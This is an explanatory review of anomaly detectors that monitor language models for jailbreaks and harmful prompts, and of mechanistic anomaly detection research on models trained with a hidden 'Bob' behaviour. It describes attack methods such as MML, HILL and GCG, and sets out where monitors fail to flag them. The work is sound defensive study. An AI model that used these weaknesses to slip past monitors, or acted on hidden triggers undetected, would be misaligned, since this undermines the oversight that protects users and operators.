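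The way distance is measured can strongly affect how well toxic texts are separated from safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones using text embeddings, the vectors that specialised language models produce to represent a text's meaning. For the same embeddings, plain distance from the safe average gave an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the space according to the spread of the safe data, gave 0.944.

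Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing the density of normal data with that of an explicit background distribution, which represents what anomalies might look like. Rescaling changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the background is a guess about attacks, and anomaly detection was originally appealing because it needed no such guess. In the length example, someone who expects attackers to write long prompts can flag the longest 1%, however length is recorded, but they can't get that expectation from the density of normal prompts.

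The proofs apply directly to activations and embeddings, which are continuous. Text is discrete, but it involves comparable choices, such as how to divide a sentence into tokens. A detector could still work, because a representation may well put attacks far from ordinary prompts. But even a builder with a perfect model of ordinary prompts has to test the detector on attacks to find out whether it does.

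### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues tested their argument that safe means typical by building a detector, T3, from about 40,000 safe prompts. Their main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as the sources, and an appendix adds Anthropic's hh-rlhf.

T3 passes each prompt through three separate embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, instead of using the activations of the model it protects. This means it can protect a model whose activations are unavailable, but it doesn't measure how that model processes an attack. The results are therefore evidence about unusual text and only indirectly about unusual activations. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the method could take activations as input instead.

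For each embedding model, T3 compares the new prompts with the reference prompts by drawing a ball around each prompt's embedding. A reference prompt's ball extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts, and a new prompt's ball extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. T3 then computes four features for each new prompt.

| Feature | Value for a new prompt | Changes with the rest of the batch? |
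|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by k × m | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | Yes |

T3 represents each prompt as twelve numbers, four features from each of three embedding models. It then fits a one-class model, which learns from normal examples alone, to the numbers for safe prompts. This model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. A prompt that fits the safe pattern poorly receives a high anomaly score.

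The features that depend on the batch contribute most of the accuracy. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the reported FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. With only those two features, it stayed below 4%.

This could be a serious weakness in deployment. Suppose a batch contains a thousand offensive tweets. Each tweet's nearest neighbours are probably other tweets, so its ball is small and may contain no reference prompts, which makes both features zero. If the same tweet arrives among 999 ordinary prompts, its neighbours are ordinary prompts and its ball must be much larger. The ball may then contain many reference prompts, in which case the tweet no longer looks isolated on these two features. This follows from the definitions, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report a test with a lone attack in ordinary traffic.

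Batch size also matters. The T3 paper proves that the expected recall of a safe prompt is k/n, where n is the number of new prompts. If k stays fixed, expected recall is about 300 times as high in a batch of 32 as in a batch of 10,000. Running T3 on batches of 32 while a language model was generating text added only 1.5% to 6% to the running time, but that experiment did not measure detection.

### What the benchmark scores measure

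T3's results vary enormously between benchmarks. The ranges below cover its two versions.

| Benchmark | Harmful examples | Reported FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.0–2.5% | 0.99 |
| HatEval | Hateful tweets | 4–5% | 0.98–0.99 |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful instructions | 16–17% | 0.96–0.97 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments from news sites | 17–21% | 0.92–0.97 |
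| HASOC | Offensive social-media posts | 19–20% | 0.92–0.96 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 45–54% | 0.76–0.86 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 59–67% | 0.76–0.81 |
| XSTest | Questions that test the line between safe and unsafe | 81–88% | 0.58–0.68 |

FPR@95 is supposed to be a share of the safe prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues may have calculated something else. In one experiment they tested T3 on 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts and reported an FPR@95 of 4.35%. That matches 2 out of 46, but no whole number out of 250 gives it. On HarmBench, every method's figure is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be for a share of 200 harmful prompts. With thousands of safe prompts, that would be a strange coincidence.

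Judging from the arithmetic, the figures are most likely the share of attacks missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe prompts. If so, T3 missed 59% to 67% of HarmBench attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Lower is better on either reading, so the ranking of the benchmarks stays the same.

T3 is impressive on several benchmarks, but learning only from safe prompts gave it no general advantage over learning from harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues' headline comparison is between T3's 2.0% on OffensEval and 75.2% for "the best baseline", a safety classifier called DuoGuard. But their results also include a lower figure, 52%, for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. On Civil Comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, with 14% against 17%. On HarmBench, a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard scored 36%, far better than T3's 59%.

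T3 did best on tweets, but its reference set consists of instructions and questions for chatbots. Even a harmless tweet differs from an instruction in length, vocabulary and purpose. T3 may therefore have been detecting tweets rather than harm, much as the one-byte network detector picked up differences in laboratory equipment. This explanation fits T3's weakest results, which came from harmful requests phrased much like ordinary ones.

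This explanation is an inference, and some results don't fit it neatly. HASOC also consists of social-media posts, yet its figure is around 20%. AdvBench consists of instructions, yet T3 did fairly well on it. Many AdvBench requests are near-copies of one another, so they may have formed tight clusters that recall and coverage could detect. Running T3 on the inoffensive tweets that OffensEval and HatEval also contain would be an easy check. If T3 flagged those too, the low error rate would have little to do with harm.

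The same problem affects the claim that T3 works across more than 14 languages. The support-vector version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages on the RTP-LX benchmark. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* explains that RTP-LX consists largely of human translations of about a thousand English prompts from a toxicity benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues used up to 800 harmful prompts per language and took all their safe prompts from OpenAssistant. They report no separate test of harmless text in each language.

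A detector that flagged everything in Hindi would score well on this test. Unfamiliar languages can't explain the whole result, because the AUROC was just as high in English, but the source of the prompts could, because the translations might all differ from OpenAssistant's requests in the same way. Ganguly and colleagues believe the scores are steady across languages because T3 detects a sign of harm that survives translation, but the scores are equally consistent with a difference in style that survives translation. Testing harmless prompts of the same kind in each language would help to separate these explanations, and would show whether T3 flags a recipe question in Hindi. The tests on specialised subjects have the same gap. T3's FPR@95 was below 1% for harmful prompts about programming and human resources, but the safe prompts came from the general collection.

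Two other experiments come closer to testing whether T3 detects harm itself. One used HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, which is encouraging because HILL's prompts are fluent and look educational. But the test used only 46 HILL prompts, all made by the same method, and the safe prompts came from Dolly alone. Testing T3 on real students' questions as well would show whether it was responding to the harm or the phrasing.

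The other used pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, in which people had preferred one response. T3 treated the preferred responses as normal and had to detect the rejected ones, but neither it nor any other method did better than chance. The two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words, and Ganguly and colleagues found that even the preferred ones contain lists of profanities. They conclude that T3 works when its reference set represents safe use and fails when that set contains the harm it should detect. They still listed hh-rlhf among the sources of their main reference set.

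OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse. T3 reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93 on it after being refitted with 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts as the reference set. This shows that T3 can learn to accept a kind of borderline prompt from thousands of examples, but not how the general version would treat such prompts without that refitting.

T3 also depends heavily on its embedding models. When Ganguly and colleagues ran it with larger ones, of four and eight billion parameters, its FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. They emphasise that it still beat the other anomaly detectors, most of which exceeded 90%. But the more capable embedding models made the same tweets look much more normal compared with the same safe prompts.

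## Turning activations into an anomaly score

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector computes about 26 million activations for a 200-token prompt, and an anomaly detector has to condense them into a single score. Its builder decides which layers and tokens to read, whether to shorten the vectors, and how to measure their distance from normal examples. Each choice discards information, and nobody knows in advance which information will reveal a new attack.

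### Which activations to read

Anomaly detectors often use only the activation vector of the prompt's last token. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how much this choice matters. They began with a guard model, a language model fine-tuned on labelled conversations to tell safe ones from unsafe ones. They then added a Mahalanobis score, a kind of distance explained below, which they fitted to safe conversations only. They used eight sets of harmful conversations. Seven contained unforeseen kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, and one resembled the guard model's training data. The guard model alone caught an average of 38.8% across the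 eight sets, while flagging 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding the anomaly score gave these averages at the same false-alarm rate:

| Source of the activations | Average over tokens | Largest value over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Five of the six versions added less than two percentage points. The sixth, which added more, used the guard model's last token, which the team had trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Training on labelled harmful conversations had apparently made the activations more useful, even to a score fitted only to safe conversations. The token's position alone can't explain the improvement, because the original model's last token also comes after all the others.

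*TrajGuard* (2026) measures distances from harmless examples while the model is writing its answer. This gives it more evidence than a detector that stops at the end of the prompt, but the model may have started to comply by the time the attack is detected.

The best layer is also hard to choose in advance. Liang and colleagues found that simple classifiers could separate plain safe and unsafe inputs with over 90% accuracy from the fourth layer of the image-reading models they tested, but only from roughly the tenth layer in text-only models. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on two 32-layer models. It worked better on the last 16 layers than on the first 16, and best on all 32.

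### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose one number in a representation varies widely among harmless inputs and another hardly varies at all. A change of 2 may be ordinary in the first number and extraordinary in the second. Mahalanobis distance allows for this. As defined in *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022), the distance of a point x from data with mean μ and covariance matrix S is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

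The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where the data vary a lot and magnifies them where the data vary little.

Suppose the harmless inputs are two-dimensional, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the two coordinates. The squared distance is then x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. If the data are Gaussian, 99% of harmless inputs have a squared distance below 9.21, so a threshold of 9.21 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

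| Input | Plain distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | No |
| (0, 1.75) | 1.75 | 12.25 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Harmful request at (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.32 | No |

The first input is farther from the average in plain distance, but only the second is unusual for these data. The harmful request passes because it lies closer to the average than most harmless inputs do. To catch it, the builder would have to lower the threshold to about 0.10, which would also flag 95% of harmless inputs.

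The squared distance of normal data from the mean equals, on average, the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions an ordinary input lies about 64 from the mean. Feng and colleagues report typical distances between 50 and 100. Because real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, a builder usually has to set the threshold using harmless calibration inputs instead of a formula.

Estimating S is a bigger problem. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with 4,096 or fewer reference examples it has no inverse. The examples then don't vary in some directions, and any movement in those directions would count as infinitely unusual. To avoid this, a builder can add a small constant to every variance, ignore the correlations, or reduce the number of dimensions.

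### What dimension reduction can remove

Principal component analysis, the standard way to reduce dimensions, finds the directions in which the reference data vary most. Keeping only the first few preserves most of the variation in normal data but may discard the directions that reveal an anomaly. In the two-dimensional example, it would keep the first number and drop the second. The input at (0, 1.75), the only one the detector flagged, would then be exactly at the average.

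Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the same effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over principal components, Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is how far the input lies along component i and λᵢ is the variance of the normal data along it. This let them compute the score from only some of the components. The classifier's vectors had 512 components, and the first nine carried about 70% of the variance.

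| Components used | Accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 0.94 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.94 |

The only nine components useful for classification were worse than the others at detecting foreign images. Plain distance did about as badly, with an AUROC of 0.89, because it gives little weight to directions in which normal data barely vary.

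House numbers, however, are only unfamiliar inputs, not attacks. An unfamiliar but harmless prompt could disturb the same low-variance directions as an attack, so keeping those directions makes a detector more sensitive to both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes trying both the full distance and a version restricted to the top components, which is sensible when nobody knows which directions the anomalies will appear in.

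### Neighbours, random splits and reconstruction

Distance from the average is a poor anomaly score when harmless inputs form separate groups. If coding questions cluster around (−5, 0) and requests for letters around (5, 0), the average is (0, 0), where there are no examples. An attack that landed there would get the lowest possible score. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* gives a similar case, in which a point differs from every example but its distance from the mean does not mark it as anomalous.

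Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by comparing the input with individual examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first divides every vector by its length, so that only direction matters. The score is then

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z is the new input's rescaled vector and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. This makes no assumption that the data are Gaussian. With k at 1, one unnoticed attack in the reference set could make similar attacks look normal, while a larger k requires several examples nearby.

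The same distance can be ordinary in a sparse region and unusual in a dense one. The local outlier factor, which the study of "quirky" models also tried, accounts for this by comparing the density around the input with the density around its neighbours. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis methods can also be combined by measuring the distance to the nearest neighbour in Mahalanobis units.

An isolation forest does without distances. It draws a random sample of reference examples, picks one of their numbers at random and splits the sample at a random value of it. It repeats this within each part until the examples are separated or the tree reaches a set depth, then builds many more trees in the same way. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after few splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, the score is

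s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c).

For samples of 512 examples, c is about 11.6. An input that takes 11.6 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 splits scores 0.79. Since each split uses a single number, the method suits short lists of informative numbers better than thousands of raw activations.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖x̂ − x‖², where x is the input and x̂ is its reconstruction.

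The second half of that expectation can fail, because an autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalies well. A simple autoencoder that compresses the two-dimensional example into one number would keep the first number and always reconstruct the second as 0. Its error on the input at (0, 1.75) would be 3.06, which helps detect that input. But it would reconstruct an input at (100, 0) perfectly, even though that input's Mahalanobis distance is 50. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that more complex autoencoders can also perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data.

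### Learning to Detect

Liang and colleagues' detector, Learning to Detect, applies an autoencoder to the outputs of supervised probes. At each layer l, a linear classifier converts the activation vector e into a probability that the input is unsafe:

C_l(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b separately for each layer. The unsafe training examples were plain harmful requests from AdvBench, and the safe ones were questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about images. The team generated a matching image for each text. They trained the classifiers on 100 safe–unsafe pairs and kept only the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate on another 100 pairs. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, the classifiers reduce 131,072 activations to at most 32 scores.

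The autoencoder then learns from 320 safe inputs which combinations of these probabilities are normal. The combination matters because an attack might look slightly unsafe at several layers without standing out at any one of them. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper, reports that safe and attacked inputs overlapped by 41% to 44% of the range at an average layer.

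The first version of the paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.9999 over five unseen attacks on each of three models. The harmless test inputs came from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images. When the team replaced them with inputs from MM-Vet2, a harder benchmark, the mean fell to between 0.97 and 0.98. The second version uses MM-Vet2 throughout and adds a sixth attack.

| Model | SEED-Bench, five attacks: AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | MM-Vet2, six attacks: AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
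|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.982 | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.984 | 76.4% |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 100% | 0.971 | 71.7% |

The near-perfect result therefore depended on which harmless inputs the attacks were compared with. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was 0.01 for SEED-Bench and 0.11 for MM-Vet2. Attacks generally scored much higher, but some MM-Vet2 inputs reached 0.75, while no attack made with the MML method scored above 0.54. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector missed every MML attack on all three models.

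MML hides a harmful request in mirrored text inside an image and supplies a scrambled list of the request's words for the model to reassemble. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an MML attack asking how to get into someone's digital assistant scored lower than a harmless request for Python code to draw a similar figure.

The old threshold would also have been too low for the new benchmark. The first version sets it at the 90th percentile of scores on a third harmless collection, which gives 0.075 for LLaVA, but the average harmless MM-Vet2 input scores above that. Setting the threshold on held-out MM-Vet2 inputs instead raised it to 0.253.

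### How unsupervised is it?

Liang and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by removing or replacing it. The ranges are average AUROCs across the three models in the first version of the paper.

| Version of the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.9999 |
| Separate threshold for each layer instead of the autoencoder | 0.71–0.88 |
| HiddenDetect's features instead of the safety classifiers | 0.63–0.81 |
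| Raw activations instead of the safety classifiers | 0.15–0.48 |

Without the classifiers, the detector did worse than guessing, tending to give harmless inputs higher anomaly scores than attacks. This may be partly because the attacks resembled the training data more closely than the harmless test inputs did. All the training images were machine-generated, as are many images in the benchmark the team used to make most of its attacks.

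This result shows that the anomaly-detection stage could not find the attacks unaided. It relied on the classifiers, which had used labelled harmful requests to discard nearly everything unrelated to safety, so "unusual" meant something close to "unusually unsafe". The result isn't strong evidence that raw activations are useless, because the autoencoder had to learn what was normal among more than 100,000 numbers from only 320 examples. A simpler score or more data might have done better.

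Using safety probabilities also helps the detector avoid flagging harmless but unusual inputs. In the second version, university-level questions about art, computer science and mathematics had average scores between 0.03 and 0.13, well below every attack's average. A detector that measured only how unusual an input was might well have flagged mathematical notation, which has little effect on the vector of safety probabilities.

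The detector doesn't depend on one particular list of harmful requests. Training the classifiers on HarmBench instead of AdvBench raised the average AUROC slightly on all three models. But both collections consist of recognisably harmful requests, so the test doesn't cover kinds of harm that neither contains. The ablation also omits an obvious comparison with the plain average of the layers' probabilities. If that average had done nearly as well, the detector would be better described as a set of supervised probes that generalise to new disguises.

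Liang and colleagues still used no jailbreaks in training, which matters because jailbreak techniques change faster than the harms behind them.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, records which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer of the model. The known prompts are 800 harmless ones, including 200 that sound dangerous, and 800 malicious ones, none of which is a jailbreak.

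For a new prompt, the detector works as follows:

1. It takes the last token's activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
3. It finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the ranking.
4. It puts these averages in order to form the prompt's path, which has 32 numbers for a 32-layer model.
5. An isolation forest, fitted only to the paths of harmless prompts, scores how unusual the path is.

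If the ten reference prompts nearest to a new prompt are all harmless, their average rank is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5. If 20 malicious prompts are nearer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts have ranks 21 to 30, and their average is 25.5. This average should stay low in every layer when the new prompt is harmless. For a jailbreak, it might rise in the middle layers, where the model's activations still resemble those for the underlying request, and fall again by the last layer.

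The ranks remove one common cause of false alarms because they don't depend on how far away a prompt's nearest neighbours are. A knitting pattern may be far from all 1,600 reference prompts, but it still gets a rank of 5.5 if its nearest neighbours are harmless.

The detector measures how close a prompt is to known malicious prompts, rather than how unfamiliar it is. The isolation forest learns only from the paths of harmless prompts, but those paths depend on the malicious half of the bank. Without that half, the ten nearest harmless prompts would always occupy positions 1 to 10, and every input would have the same path. A new kind of harm that resembled none of the known malicious prompts could therefore have an ordinary path.

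Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten jailbreak methods and four language models, and compared it with seven other defences. It had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. Its average for each model was between 0.92 and 0.95, and its lowest single result was 0.835. Other defences sometimes did better on one attack but much worse on another. GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients, reached 0.979 on one attack against Llama 2 and 0.252 on another.

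They say the reference bank and the test prompts came from different datasets, but AdvBench supplied about a third of the malicious bank and all the requests that the attacks disguised. The bank could therefore have contained a jailbreak's original request or a near-copy. This probably doesn't explain the results. In a separate test on Llama 2, when all the malicious prompts came from another collection, SafeRLHF, AUROCs were between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on the harmless prompts used. When they all came from AdvBench, AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.89.

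The detector's performance also depends on its settings. On three attacks, the average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind in the bank, 0.938 with the standard 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. It fell from 0.938 to 0.878 when a one-class support vector machine replaced the isolation forest. If the team chose the standard settings after seeing results like these, the attacks influenced the detector even though they were never in its training data.

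The detection rate also depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. These are the results for GCG, an attack that uses an automated search to find text to append to a harmful request:

| False-alarm rate | HiddenDetect's detection rate | Manifold Trajectory Kinetics' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 52% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 88% | 95% |

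Manifold Trajectory Kinetics does better at every rate, but at 0.1% it still misses about four attacks in five. All these figures come from its developers.

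## Detecting unusual model behaviour when the input looks ordinary

A detector that measures how unusual an input's representation is will tend to miss a harmful request that the model represents much like an everyday one. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which instead looks for an unusual reason behind the model's output. If a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, its internal computation may differ from normal even if the input and output look ordinary. This reasoning is the strongest theoretical argument that a detector could catch ordinary-looking attacks.

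### The vault and the camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every training example, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. The normal explanation for the model's predictions is that the cameras pick up light from an object that stays where it is.

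Now suppose a thief is about to swap the diamond for a replica between two frames. An accurate model still predicts the same pictures, but the normal explanation for them no longer holds, because the cameras will be filming the replica. Someone who knew the normal explanation might notice this from the model's internal computation.

A detector should raise an alarm when a model processes an ordinary input in an unusual way, but not when it processes an unusual input in its normal way. In principle, such a detector would help with some of the cases that a detector of unusual inputs gets wrong. The knitting pattern would not raise an alarm if the model looked for the mistake much as it checks any other text. The injected invoice request would, because the assistant normally forwards an invoice when its user asks, and this time the instruction came from a web page.

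Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons for a model's output could still miss the scam disguised as a bank notice. The model writes the notice because a user asked for one, which is the usual reason, and the harm comes from what the user plans to do with it.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs a set of examples in which the model behaves normally for normal reasons, and a definition of a "reason". ARC doesn't have a general definition, but it works through a simple case in which an output can come about in several separate ways, each with a known probability. The builder assumes that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the normal examples. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the examples might then be the full set of good reasons, and the detector flags a new case if at least one of these sets doesn't explain it.

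Suppose the diamond appears safe for three reasons, with these invented shares:

| Reason | Share of normal examples | Flagged with ε at 1%? | Flagged with ε at 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98% | No | No |
| A guard stops a thief | 1.5% | No | Yes |
| A faulty camera repeats an old picture | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 1%, the builder must cover at least 99% of the examples. Leaving out the faulty camera still leaves 99.5% covered, so the camera fault might be a bad reason. Leaving out the guard leaves only 98.5% covered, so the guard must be a good reason. With ε at 2%, 98.5% is enough, so the guard might be a bad reason too. The rule therefore flags rare reasons, much as an ordinary anomaly detector flags rare inputs.

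False alarms are therefore still a problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any training example, a new way of stopping a thief would be just as unfamiliar as tampering with the cameras. ARC acknowledges that the detector might flag both as equally suspicious. Adding a pressure plate under the diamond might help. If the thief is stopped, the diamond's presence explains both the camera picture and the plate's reading, whereas a successful thief has to fake each one separately. ARC had mostly set this idea aside, and it isn't obvious what would serve as the pressure plate for a chatbot's answer.

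The argument also assumes that a detector can tell different reasons apart with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an old test for prime numbers to show why this might fail. To test a number n, someone picks a smaller number a and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, but so do some rare non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, whichever a is picked. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

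The test gives the same result for 561 as for a prime, but its intermediate steps can reveal the difference. When a = 2, one of the intermediate powers leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. This gives some hope of finding attacks in a model's intermediate computation. But people used the simpler test for a long time before anyone found the better one, and someone building a detector may likewise not know which intermediate values to check.

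Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently, but he put the chance that a suitable formal version of the assumption is true at only about 20%. An ARC researcher writes in a later account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. ARC had largely deprioritised the work. According to *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's returning executive director has since made finding mechanistic explanations, and using them to detect misbehaviour, the main focus for six months.

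### Alice and Bob

Nobody can yet test the full idea, because it requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour. Researchers can more easily train two mechanisms into a model and check whether ordinary anomaly scores differ between them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt named Alice, and to answer using a rule that is sometimes wrong when it named Bob.

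Bob adds two numbers by increasing the first digit of the correct sum by one, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. He decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich, which often gives the right answer. For example, he and Alice agree that Tokyo is in the north, but his reason is bad. In the vault example too, the output is the same but the reason for it is different.

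The team fitted the detector only to Alice's easiest questions, the bottom quarter by difficulty. They then tested whether it scored Bob's hardest questions higher than Alice's hardest. They separated easy from hard because people can check a model's answers only on questions they can answer themselves, so only those answers can serve as trusted examples. A detector that merely flags hard questions would also do badly on this test, because it would flag Alice's as well as Bob's.

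To build the detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers from the activations. They combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. The best probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across models and 11 tasks. One of them scored above 0.99 on eight tasks and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob.

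There is a simpler explanation for this result than the theory. Every prompt in the reference set contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do perfectly by flagging any prompt that didn't. EleutherAI later made the test harder by replacing Alice and Bob with two groups of 16 names. Four of the names replacing Alice appeared in the reference set and the other 12 in the test, so an unfamiliar name was no longer enough to identify which group a prompt belonged to.

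The original detector did significantly worse on this version with Mistral 7B, a small open model. EleutherAI tried many alternatives, and the best was the Mahalanobis distance of the activations themselves, with an average AUROC of 0.87 over ten tasks. This detector was nearly perfect on most of the tasks and poor on the rest.

Another detector reached 0.94, but it also used unlabelled statistics from the test questions, which included many of Bob's. Bob's questions all followed the same rule, so they could stand out as a group. An operator trying to catch a new attack the first time it appears has no such group to look for.

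### Where the detectors stopped working

EleutherAI had kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of these experiments to check the results at the end. The detectors did about as well as before on arithmetic and much worse on everything else. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the 2025 paper on this work, gives the average and best AUROC across detectors for each task. These are some of them:

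| Task | Mistral 7B: average (best) | Llama 3.1 8B: average (best) | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) | Yes |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) | No |
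| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) | No |

In the last three Llama results, the model behaved no differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. The failures are populations and sentiment, where Llama did answer differently for Bob but the average detector did no better than guessing.

The split between easy and hard questions may explain part of this. For city populations, the correct answer was "yes" to all of Alice's easy questions and "no" to all of her hard ones, so even her normal test questions differed sharply from the reference set. But the detectors still worked on Mistral despite the same shift.

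EleutherAI found a better predictor in the distance between the two groups' centres. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice and Bob at some layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups combined, their separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance. According to the 2025 paper, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their centres accounts for S/4 of the total variance. A detector could therefore work well when the switch from Alice to Bob explained only 2.5% of the variation in activations, but not when it explained less than 0.25%.

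Computing S requires examples of Bob, so a builder can't use it to predict whether a detector will catch behaviour that nobody has seen. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in how the models' outputs varied, but the correlations were weak. The group called the Llama results discouraging and stopped prioritising the work.

Changing the anomaly score would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a score that counts features never active in the reference set. Methods that estimate how internal changes would alter the answer were less closely correlated, at 0.60, and occasionally worked where the others failed. Simply combining the two approaches did not improve results.

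One result does support Christiano's central idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they disagree, so it could detect Bob even when his answer was correct. But it may have been detecting the model's response to a Bob-like name rather than its use of Bob's rule.

The paper concludes that no detector works across all models and tasks, but that simple ones may be useful as weak detectors where little is at stake. The results for Llama on Populations are enough to refute any general guarantee. They show that a model can answer for a different reason without any of the tested detectors flagging its activations as unusual.

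### Comparing behaviour instead of activations

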